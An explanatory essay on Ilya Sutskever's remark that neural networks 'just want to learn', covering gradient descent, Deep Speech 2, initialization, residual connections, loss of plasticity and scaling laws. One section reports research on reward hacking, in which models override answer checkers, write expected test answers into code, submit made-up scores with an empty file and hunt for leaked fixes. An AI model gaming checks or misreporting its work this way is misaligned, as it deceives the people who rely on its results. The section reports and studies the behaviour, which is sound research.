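# "The models just want to learn": Sutskever's remark as a guide to AI progress

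## What Sutskever is reported to have said

"The models, they just want to learn" is a remark about neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he heard it from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in the mid-2010s. Amodei took it to mean that a network will learn whatever people train it on, as long as they give it good data, make it big enough and avoid numerical blunders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has since used the line in forecasting AI progress.

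Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Amodei came to AI from physics and biology. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that he joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014, moved to Google Brain, went to OpenAI in 2016 and left in December 2020 to start Anthropic.

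### What it is for a network to learn

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. The smallest possible network has one parameter. Suppose a program calculates taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometers by a single parameter, w, which starts at 1. Its training data is one 2-kilometer ride that cost $6. The program's answer is 2 × 1 = 2, which is $4 too low. Squaring this error gives the loss, 16, which measures how badly the network does on its training task.

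Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving w in small steps. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w, here 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the program's answer becomes $3.60 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28, and after enough steps it settles near 3.

Someone then asks about a 5-kilometer ride, which was not in the training data, and the program outputs $15. If that is the true fare, the program generalizes, meaning it does well on cases outside its training data. If the taxi company charges a flat fee plus a rate per kilometer, the answer is wrong, and no amount of training on that one ride would fix it.

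Large networks have billions of parameters, arranged in layers that feed one another, and the calculation used to train them is called compute. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. The input is a stretch of text, the target is the next piece of it, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the piece that came next. In reinforcement learning (RL), nobody supplies the target. The taxi program would quote fares, and training would adjust w to favour the quotes that passengers accepted and paid.

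### Two tellings of one conversation

Amodei told the story in August 2023 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said he had met Sutskever "just before OpenAI started" and that the remark was one of the first things Sutskever told him. He compared it to a Zen koan. Amodei then explained in his own words that the models will learn if people clear away the obstacles, give them good data and "enough space to operate in", and don't set up the numbers badly.

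The second account, from November 2024, is in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amodei dates the conversation to "around 2016 or 2017", and the words around the central phrase are slightly different. He adds that the models want to solve the problem "regardless of what the problem is". When Fridman suggested that the lesson was to get out of their way, Amodei agreed and added, "Don't impose your own ideas about how they should learn."

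Both versions come from memory, seven or more years after the event. The phrase "they just want to learn" appears in both, and it is probably safe to attribute that much to Sutskever. The list of obstacles and the advice against imposing ideas are Amodei's commentary.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Big Technology describes a dinner that both men attended at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park before OpenAI existed. Amodei considered joining the new organization, but went to Google instead and moved to OpenAI ten months later. That fits the earlier date for their meeting, though the profile doesn't mention the remark. The "2016 or 2017" in the later account may refer to when Amodei became convinced, since he dates his growing belief and the conversation together.

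The date of the remark slightly affects how strong the story is as evidence. In 2015 Amodei had worked only on speech, so the remark would have been a prediction about other problems. By 2017 he had watched networks train on several problems, and it would have been closer to a summary of what he had seen.

### What Amodei had seen at Baidu

Andrew Ng, who ran Baidu's AI group, had a $100 million budget and gave his new recruits the simple assignment of building the best speech recognition system they could. Amodei thinks he was lucky to get that assignment, because a postdoc has to come up with something that looks clever and new, while he had plenty of data and processors and could try the obvious things. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that the results improved consistently as he added layers, trained for longer, and put in new data while repeating it less. He told Fridman that he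 "didn't measure things precisely in those days".

His team did publish measurements, however, in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015). (The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, which is why Amodei comes first.) The team trained a network of 68 million parameters on random fractions of about 12,000 hours of transcribed English speech. On ordinary recordings outside the training set, the network's word error rate was 29.2% after training on 120 hours, 13.8% after 1,200 hours and 8.5% after the full 12,000. On noisy recordings, the rates were 51.0%, 23.0% and 13.6%.

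The team described this as a power law, meaning that multiplying the data by a given factor always removes the same share of the errors. They put that share at about 40% for every tenfold increase, but in their own results the first tenfold increase removed more than half of the errors, and only the second removed about 40%. Among networks of one type, increasing the size from 18 million to 100 million parameters also cut the error rate on ordinary speech from 10.6% to 7.8%.

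Amodei, who was new to the field, at first assumed that he had found a quirk of speech recognition. Sutskever, whose experience was mainly in images and translation, described the same thing as a property of networks in general, and Amodei said he then understood that it "was broad."

Sutskever's remark alone is weak evidence, but it gave Amodei a hypothesis to carry into other work. He says that between 2014 and 2017 he "saw the same thing over and over again", including in the video game Dota and in robotics. Those repeated observations are a better reason for his belief than the remark. However, he was recalling them after his bet on scaling had succeeded, and he acknowledges that his fixation on scaling "may just have been random".

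### Sutskever in his own words

The claim that Sutskever said "the models just want to learn" comes from Amodei. Sutskever himself does not seem to have said it in any interview, talk or article on record, but there is good evidence that he held the view at the time.

The closest thing to the remark is in Sutskever's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest blog post from January 2015. He warned readers to choose the random starting values of the parameters with care, because a bad choice makes it look as if the network can't learn at all. He went on: "But we know that neural networks learn once the conditions are set." This is Amodei's version without the word "want". That August he told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that if you train a very large, deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed".

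He traced the conviction to about 2010. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* he recalls the moment when his colleague James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch, which many researchers had thought impossible. His argument had two parts. A method has to be powerful enough to contain a solution, and people have to be able to train it to find that solution. Slides by Sutskever that Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, used for a Toronto course make the point by contrast. Python code can express nearly anything, but no learning algorithm could produce it from examples. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, is easy to train and too weak for hard problems. Deep networks were supposed to have both virtues. (The slides predate networks that write Python, which they now do very well.)

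*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) applied this beyond images, to translation. It presented a general method for turning one sequence into another that makes "minimal assumptions on the sequence structure". In a 2015 podcast interview, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever called the step from images to sequences "mainly a technicality".

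Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever in Toronto, gives an independent account in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He remembers Sutskever "always preaching" that a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this was a cop-out and that the field would also need new ideas. He now says that Sutskever was basically right, but that new ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, "helped a lot".

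The remark leaves out that Sutskever's confidence in 2015 was limited to supervised learning, in which people provide the right answer for every example. He called learning without such labels "completely mysterious" in the blog post and told Beyer that he couldn't even say what one should want from it. Pretraining on raw text, where the next word serves as the label, later turned out to be a way around this problem, but he did not claim to see one in early 2015.

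### What "want" means here

"The models want to learn" is shorthand for saying that gradient descent tends to move a network's parameters towards values that lower the loss. "Want" is figurative here, as it is when people say that water "wants" to run downhill. In the taxi example, the parameter w moved towards 3 because a procedure outside it computed a slope and changed the number. When the procedure stops, w stays where it is.

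In a 2015 interview transcribed by Interconnects, Sutskever calls the learning algorithm "very, very greedy", a technical term for a method that always takes the best immediate step. It can improve a connection between input and output only if some trace of one already exists. The algorithm also doesn't always reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step moves w from 1 to 5.8 and raises the loss from 16 to about 31, and later steps raise it further.

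The shorthand is also no guide to whether a network will learn what its makers intended, or to what it will do once trained. Amodei told Fridman that if you train for some goal with enough compute, you get that goal. His example was RL from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. He said this produces what people like after looking at the answers briefly, which may differ from what is good for them in the long run. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale".

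### Four claims in one phrase

As Amodei tells it, the remark contains at least four claims: networks learn once the obstacles are gone, this holds across tasks, hand-built guidance hurts, and the pattern will continue. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

The core of the remark is that networks learn once the obstacles are gone, a claim that risks being true by definition. An obstacle is anything in the data, size, numerics or objective of a training run that stops the loss from falling as it otherwise would, so if a network fails, one can always say that some obstacle remains. Amodei came close to this in replying to people who saw robotics as a counterexample. He said that the data was scarce and that the usual pattern held within the data there was. He may well have been right, but the claim has content only if someone can name the obstacle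 in advance, remove it and see the loss fall. Sutskever reported one case where he couldn't do this. He tried to train networks on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and succeeded with 25 bits and with 29, but never with 31. He concluded only that he hadn't managed longer strings, not that they were impossible.

Amodei's "regardless of what the problem is" goes well beyond what Sutskever argued in 2015. Sutskever reasoned that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so anything a person can do in a tenth of a second takes no more than about ten steps in a row, and a large ten-layer network should be able to do it too. That argument covers recognizing a face or a spoken word, but not proving a theorem. He also wrote that nobody could tell in advance whether a deep network would solve a given problem, unless it had already solved a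 similar one.

The warning against hand-built guidance appears only in the 2024 telling, where Amodei equates it with the bitter lesson. This is Richard Sutton's 2019 thesis that general methods using more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The warning does not follow from the core claim, because a network that can learn unaided might still learn faster with help. *Deep Speech 2* is evidence both for and against the warning. Amodei and colleagues replaced a pipeline of hand-engineered parts with one network and used nearly the same design for English and Mandarin. But they also worked extensively on the network's structure and attached a separate language model to help choose the final words.

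The remark is interesting to forecasters because of its further claim that the pattern will continue. But it contains no rate or date, and forecasters can't learn from it how much data or compute the next improvement will take, or whether people will be able to supply it. Amodei acknowledged to Fridman that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years will resemble the last ten. In early 2026, he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei* that he still held the hypothesis he had formed by 2017. Sutskever had already described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow.

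## How removing an obstacle lets a network learn

Amodei's fullest list of what a network needs comes from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in about 2017. He went through it again in early 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The document argued that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that progress depends on a few factors, of which he remembers seven. The first five are compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can "scale to the moon". The last two concern normalization or conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. (He also recalls that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out when he wrote it, which would make the date 2018.)

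### What goes wrong when something is missing

A larger network and more training steps both require more compute. The one-parameter taxi program is too small for a company that adds a flat fee, because no value of w gives the right fare for every ride. Training can also stop too early. After two steps w had reached only 2.28, so stopping there would have left a program that undercharged, even though its size and data were fine for that one ride.

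Now suppose the program has a hundred parameters and still only one ride to learn from. Countless settings would produce $6 for that ride, and most would give the wrong fare for the next one. More rides narrow the choice only if they differ from one another, so a thousand 2-kilometer rides would be little better than one.

Amodei saw the importance of breadth in the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on literary text, which he remembers as fan fiction, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to generalize. Amodei recalls that a model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, a rough form of statistical regression, without having been trained on that exact task. He thinks RL is now repeating this history, as training that began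 with mathematics contests has spread to code and many other tasks.

The objective determines what the training signal measures. When Patel asked Amodei in 2023 what he would blame if scaling stalled, his answers included a shortage of data or compute, the wrong network design, and a flaw in next-word prediction. In a computer program, a few rare words or symbols may decide whether the code works, but the loss also counts all the ordinary ones around them, which could obscure the important part of the signal. Amodei didn't expect this, but if it happened, he would turn to RL, which takes more work because somebody has to design the measure of success.

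### Why a deep network is hard to train

The two numerical items on the list are the least intuitive, and they held the field back for years. Training finds the slope of the loss for each layer by starting from the error at the output and working backwards, multiplying the signal at every layer by a factor that depends on that layer's parameters.

Suppose the factor is 0.8 at each of 50 layers. The signal that reaches the first layer is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, of its original size, so the early layers hardly change even though the network may be making huge errors. If the factor is 1.2, the signal grows about 9,000-fold, and the early layers make enormous jumps, like the taxi program when the step size was too large. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. A single step size can't fix either of them because the late layers receive a signal of ordinary size. With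 vanishing gradients, for example, a step large enough to move the first layer would be far too large for the last.

The easiest remedy is to choose the random starting values well. Each layer consists of many small calculators called units. Suppose every unit multiplies the signals from 100 units in the previous layer by random parameters and adds up the results. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum is typically only 10 times the size of a single term, 10 being the square root of 100. Parameters with a typical size of 0.1 therefore give a factor of 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the signal keeps its strength. With 0.08 the factor would be 0.8, and with 0.12 it would be 1.2. (Units also apply a further function to the sum, which changes the ideal value somewhat.) Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, suspected that networks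 are harder to train when these factors are far from 1. They proposed a way to choose starting values that keeps the factors closer to 1, and it made training substantially faster.

Even good starting values change during training, so normalization corrects the scale again at every step. It measures the typical size of a layer's outputs and divides by it. If a layer shrinks its signals to 0.8 of their former size, normalization scales them back up by a factor of 1.25. The backward signal goes through the same division.

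A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output F(x), so the layer passes on x + F(x), and the backward signal is multiplied by 1 plus whatever F contributes. Over 50 layers, a contribution of 0.01 per layer multiplies the signal by about 1.6, and a contribution of −0.01 multiplies it by about 0.6, both of which are harmless. A contribution of 0.2 at every layer would bring back the factor of 1.2 and the explosion, so designers still have to control the scale in other ways.

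### Starting values and momentum

Sutskever's 2015 advice to choose starting values carefully drew on his own experiments. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) studied networks that many researchers considered almost impossible to train by simple gradient descent. The main test used networks of 7 to 11 layers, each trained for 750,000 steps to compress an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it.

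They first varied only the scale of the starting values. At the standard scale, the network finished training with an error of 0.074. Doubling the scale raised the error slightly, to 0.083, and quadrupling it raised the error to 0.35. But halving the scale gave an error of 16, more than 200 times the error at the standard scale. This may be because halving the factor at each of ten layers makes the signal about a thousand times weaker by the time it reaches the first layer.

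The other ingredient was momentum, which makes each step a mixture of the current slope and the previous step. The new step is v′ = μv − εg, where v is the previous step, g is the slope, ε is the step size and μ is a number between 0 and 1. If the slope keeps pointing the same way, the steps build up. They can grow to ten times their length without momentum when μ = 0.9, and to a hundred times when μ = 0.99. This helps where the loss falls gently but steadily in one direction, because plain gradient descent is slow there.

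Sutskever and colleagues used a variant of momentum that measures the slope slightly ahead of the current position. Compared with training without momentum, it cut the error from 0.48 to 0.074 on drawn curves, from 2.1 to 0.73 on handwritten digits, and from 36.4 to 7.7 on faces. A much more complicated training method, once they had improved it, did a little better on all three, at 0.058, 0.69 and 7.5.

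They also tried recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same connections at each step. A recurrent network that reads 80 steps behaves like one with 80 layers, so the scale of those connections is critical. The network quickly loses what it has read if the scale factor is below 1, and the gradients explode if it is far above 1, so the team chose 1.1. On a task that required adding numbers from different parts of a long sequence, the network failed in 39% of cases without momentum and in 0.025% with the best setting.

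Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random starting values had probably failed because the values were poor. This strongly supports the core of Sutskever's remark. People had blamed depth when networks didn't learn, but the same kinds of networks learned once their starting values were changed. However, the results concern only the error on the training data, and the team deliberately left aside how to make a network generalize.

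### A deeper network that did worse

Better starting values and normalization soon let researchers train networks with tens of layers, but then another obstacle appeared. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. They began with "plain" networks, which just stack one layer on another. On images outside the training set, the 18-layer network was wrong 27.94% of the time and the 34-layer network 28.54%.

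The deeper network did worse on its own training images throughout training, as well as on new images, so the cause can't be that it memorized the training images. It also had enough capacity to match the 18-layer network. One could copy the 18-layer network into it and set the remaining 16 layers to pass their input along unchanged, and the two networks would perform identically. A solution at least that good existed, but gradient descent didn't find it.

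Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned that ordinary layers have trouble learning to pass their input along unchanged. A residual connection makes this easy, since the layer only has to push F(x) towards zero. They added such connections to both networks without adding any parameters. The 18-layer network's error barely changed, at 27.88%, but the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.03%. Residual connections also let them train deeper networks, and one with 152 layers reached an error of 21.43%.

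| Network | Error without residual connections | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Kaiming He and colleagues used residual connections to train very deep networks before they understood why plain ones were so hard to train. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because their plain networks already used normalization and the backward signals had a healthy size. Training the plain networks for three times as long didn't solve the problem. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for future work.

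This makes Amodei's list look a little less simple. "Get the numerics right" is good advice, but in 2014 nobody could have followed it to a 152-layer network without first having He and colleagues' idea. Following the memo's last two items therefore takes some of the cleverness that the memo plays down. In the memo's defense, the idea contains no knowledge about cats or cars, and the same connections are useful for text and speech.

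The team then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with 50,000 training images. A plain network of 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the best residual network of that depth got 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty and made errors on fewer than 0.1% of its training images, but its error on new images rose to 7.93%. The team attributed this to overfitting. Numerical problems no longer held the network back, but in their view the dataset was too small for its 19.4 million parameters, so the network had fitted the peculiarities of the training images.

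### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In all of these experiments, the network learned one fixed task and then stopped. The results can differ when the tasks keep changing. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made thousands of small tasks from pairs of ImageNet categories, such as telling cats from houses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the same network trained on the tasks one after another. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a network that keeps its ability to learn should do about as well on the last as on the first.

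On early tasks the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task they did about as badly as a linear network, the simplest kind, and some did worse. The team calls this decline in the ability to learn new tasks "loss of plasticity". It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after learning new ones.

In a second experiment, the network started with five categories of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting them wasn't the problem. At first, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network retrained from scratch. After 40 categories the earlier training became a handicap, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% below that of the retrained one. Many of its units had gone dormant, meaning almost never active, and others had become near copies of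 one another.

The proposed cure is continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few units to random values during ordinary training. The algorithm tracks how strongly each unit activates and how large its outgoing connections are. It picks the unit that contributes least, gives it new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing ones to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units get a grace period before they can be replaced. In the 100-category experiment, the algorithm replaced roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 steps, and this was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

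Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component, but their own results are more mixed. L2 regularization, an old technique that penalizes large parameters, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks with no added randomness. It did less well when a simulated ant had to learn to walk. On that problem, a standard RL method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, while continual backpropagation with a little L2 regularization kept improving. The team also found that normalization and some other popular methods made the loss of plasticity worse, so a technique that removes an obstacle when a network learns one task can create one when it has to learn many.

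Richard Sutton, who wrote the bitter lesson essay, is a co-author of the 2024 paper. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. According to the episode's summary, Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but the paper's two main image experiments measured plasticity and were designed to exclude the effects of forgetting, so they are not much evidence for this.

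It is uncertain how much any of this matters for language models. The 2024 team considered a systematic study of them too expensive, and companies generally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. Amodei points out that a trained model can also adapt by picking up new information and patterns from a long enough text it is given, without changing its parameters.

### Learning something other than the intended task

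A network can also learn very well and still disappoint its makers, because gradient descent lowers the loss in whatever way it can. The writer Gwern Branwen describes the mildest form of this problem in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) with the phrase "neural nets are lazy". Gwern suggests that a large network contains many possible partial solutions, and that the quickest to learn are those that memorize examples or rely on superficial features. If the network, the data or the training is too limited, the network still relies on one of these when training ends.

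For a network learning to predict sums, storing a table of answers is at first easier than learning how to add, and the table is right for every sum in it. But text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to store. As training continues, the table grows and still misses cases, until a general method for adding predicts the text better and replaces it. If Gwern is right, more compute and more varied data fix this kind of shortcut.

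They don't help when the objective itself favors the shortcut. Suppose the taxi program earns a point each time a passenger accepts its quote. Training will push w towards zero, since everybody accepts a free ride, and training for longer will push it closer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

Amodei made a related argument in 2023 when he warned that scale does not guarantee good values. A model trained to predict text learns facts about what tends to follow what, but not what it should value. "There aren't bits for that," he said. To predict a novel well, for example, the model has to get the cruel characters right as well as the kind ones, and nothing in the loss favors either.

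*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking can spread beyond the problems on which a model learns it. In training, the models could earn the reward honestly or by overriding the program that checked their answers. On a separate set of coding problems, the rate of reward hacking in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialized for code, was 4% before the training and 41% after fine-tuning on examples and then RL. In Qwen3-8B, it was still only 3% after the fine-tuning and rose to 17% after RL. The models also cheated differently on the new problems, by writing the expected test answers directly into their code.

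Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same design and pretraining. The model trained mainly on example answers took illegitimate shortcuts 0.6% of the time, and the one trained by RL did so 13.9% of the time. Their training differed in everything after pretraining, so RL may not account for the whole gap. In one case, the RL-trained model was supposed to build and test a prediction program. It read the checking script, which never opened the program, and then submitted made-up scores with an empty file.

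Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to files containing the answers, cut the shortcuts by 87.7% without making the models worse at the tasks. Changing the model's character beforehand seems less reliable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training a model to follow written values did not prevent reward hacking once RL began to reward it.

Fixing the environment does not immediately undo what a model has learned, though. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models hard programming problems after making sure the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui regards this as a habit from earlier RL, in environments where such searches had worked.

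Some models engage in reward hacking far more often than others. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan published tests covering 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures don't show the cause, but such a wide gap between two current models suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train them.

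## From the remark to scaling laws and the bitter lesson

Somebody can believe that "the models just want to learn" without knowing whether ten times the compute will make a model slightly better or vastly better. To find out, researchers have to train many networks of different sizes and fit a formula to the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Amodei guided the project, and the team thanked Sutskever, among others, for discussions and feedback.

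### How the loss falls with compute

The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When they had plenty of data and chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss on new text followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3 falls to 2.67. This raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

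Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowered it by about 6%, as long as nothing else ran short. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei compared model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when one of them runs out. The network's proportions mattered much less. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports Amodei's view that scale matters more than cleverness, although both networks were transformers.

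Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the loss follows a power law, and that this made it hard to know when to trust the formula. Amodei's guess, which he calls "pure speculation", is that language has a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, and that larger networks learn more of the rare ones. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, and a larger one also learns which verbs make sense. If the patterns get rarer smoothly, the loss should fall smoothly as networks grow.

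### Size, data and a floor

Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any new compute on larger models. Given ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other developers took a similar approach. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They gave two main reasons for their disagreement with Kaplan's team. That team had used the same schedule for shrinking the step size in every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Many of that team's models were also very small, and the trend bends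 slightly as models grow.

With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, the new formula was:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Gopher, this gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. The last term is about five times the middle one, so Gopher's shortage of data added far more to its loss than its limited size did. The team then trained Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

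This is a good answer to the worry that "networks learn once the obstacles are gone" is true by definition. Hoffmann's team named the obstacle, predicted what would happen when they removed it, and turned out to be right. (Chinchilla also used a somewhat better version of gradient descent, so the data may not deserve all the credit.)

The 1.69 is a floor that even a perfect model could not get below, because nobody can be certain of the next word. It makes a big difference to extrapolation. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.86. That is only 4% lower than Chinchilla's, whereas the 2020 formula would give an 11% drop, although the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 29%. In 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* extended a power law with no floor to a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute and got 1.24. The losses come from different collections of text,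 so they aren't strictly comparable, but 1.24 is well below Hoffmann's floor. Kaplan's team had warned that their trends would break down, perhaps at a loss of around 1.7.

### After Chinchilla

Both formulas are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have since revised them. Hoffmann's rule minimizes the cost of training, but a company also pays every time somebody uses the model. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews later laws that include this cost, and others that cover "over-training", or training a small model on far more data than Hoffmann's rule recommends. Better data also shifts the whole scaling curve.

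A harder problem is that compute has been growing faster than the supply of good text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hoffmann's formula treats every token as new. Reading a billion tokens ten times should not be as good as reading ten billion once. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), repeating the data up to about four times did almost no harm in earlier experiments, and further repetition continued to help up to about 16 times but no longer helped at 40. Lovelace and colleagues add an overfitting penalty to Hoffmann's formula and find that, past a certain point, a larger model is a better use of compute than another pass through the same text.

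*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) fixes another flaw in Hoffmann's formula, which has the loss rising without limit as the data shrinks. A model that has learned nothing can still guess, so its loss has a maximum. Bryant's formula keeps the loss between this maximum and the floor, and becomes Hoffmann's when data is plentiful. It extrapolated better than the alternatives on all five published sets of language-model results that Bryant tried.

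These corrections to the idea of a scaling law show that the exact numbers are fragile, but none of them suggests that the loss stops falling. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

### Does a lower loss mean new abilities?

Few people care about the loss for its own sake. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) therefore distinguish two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that the loss keeps falling as a power law as compute grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls.

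They call the weak hypothesis "falsifiable yet uninteresting". It would be false if the loss stopped falling, but that would hardly matter if the loss were unrelated to what models can do. The strong hypothesis does matter, but in their view nobody can test it, because its supporters don't say in advance which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model fails to do something new, a supporter can always say that the next one will.

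Some sudden jumps in ability may also come from how people score tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who studied arithmetic in the GPT models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the test counts only fully correct answers, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image tasks by choosing a measure that would create them.

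However, the strong hypothesis is untestable partly because Rushing and Gomez-Lavin follow Schaeffer's team in counting an ability as emergent only if it arrives unpredictably. That definition rules out predicting an emergent ability in advance and testing the prediction. A more modest version would predict the score on a specific task at a given loss or amount of compute, and researchers have since tested such predictions.

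*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases. On each task, the results for all the models fell on a single curve relating loss to score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used a simple power law to predict accuracy directly from compute, rather than from loss, for models with the same number of training tokens per parameter.

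Such predictions have a limited range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful only when the largest model used to make them had at least about 1% of the target model's compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several failures, including cases where models with the same loss performed substantially differently on tasks.

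The weak hypothesis is more interesting than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin allow, because the loss contains a lot of information about performance on familiar tests. They are still right about abilities that no existing model has, because there is no trend to extrapolate if every smaller model scores no better than chance.

### Why predicting text might require intelligence

*The Scaling Hypothesis* tries to explain why a falling loss should bring new abilities at all. Gwern's hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. (Gwern also uses the phrase "weak scaling hypothesis", but for the view that researchers must first invent the parts of a mind one by one and can then scale each of them.)

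Gwern follows a model through training, measuring its loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and humans get to roughly 0.7. Most of the reduction therefore comes from trivial knowledge, and later improvements in understanding barely lower the average loss. Always matching "he" or "she" to the right name, for example, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions require the most reasoning, because the model has already learned the easy patterns.

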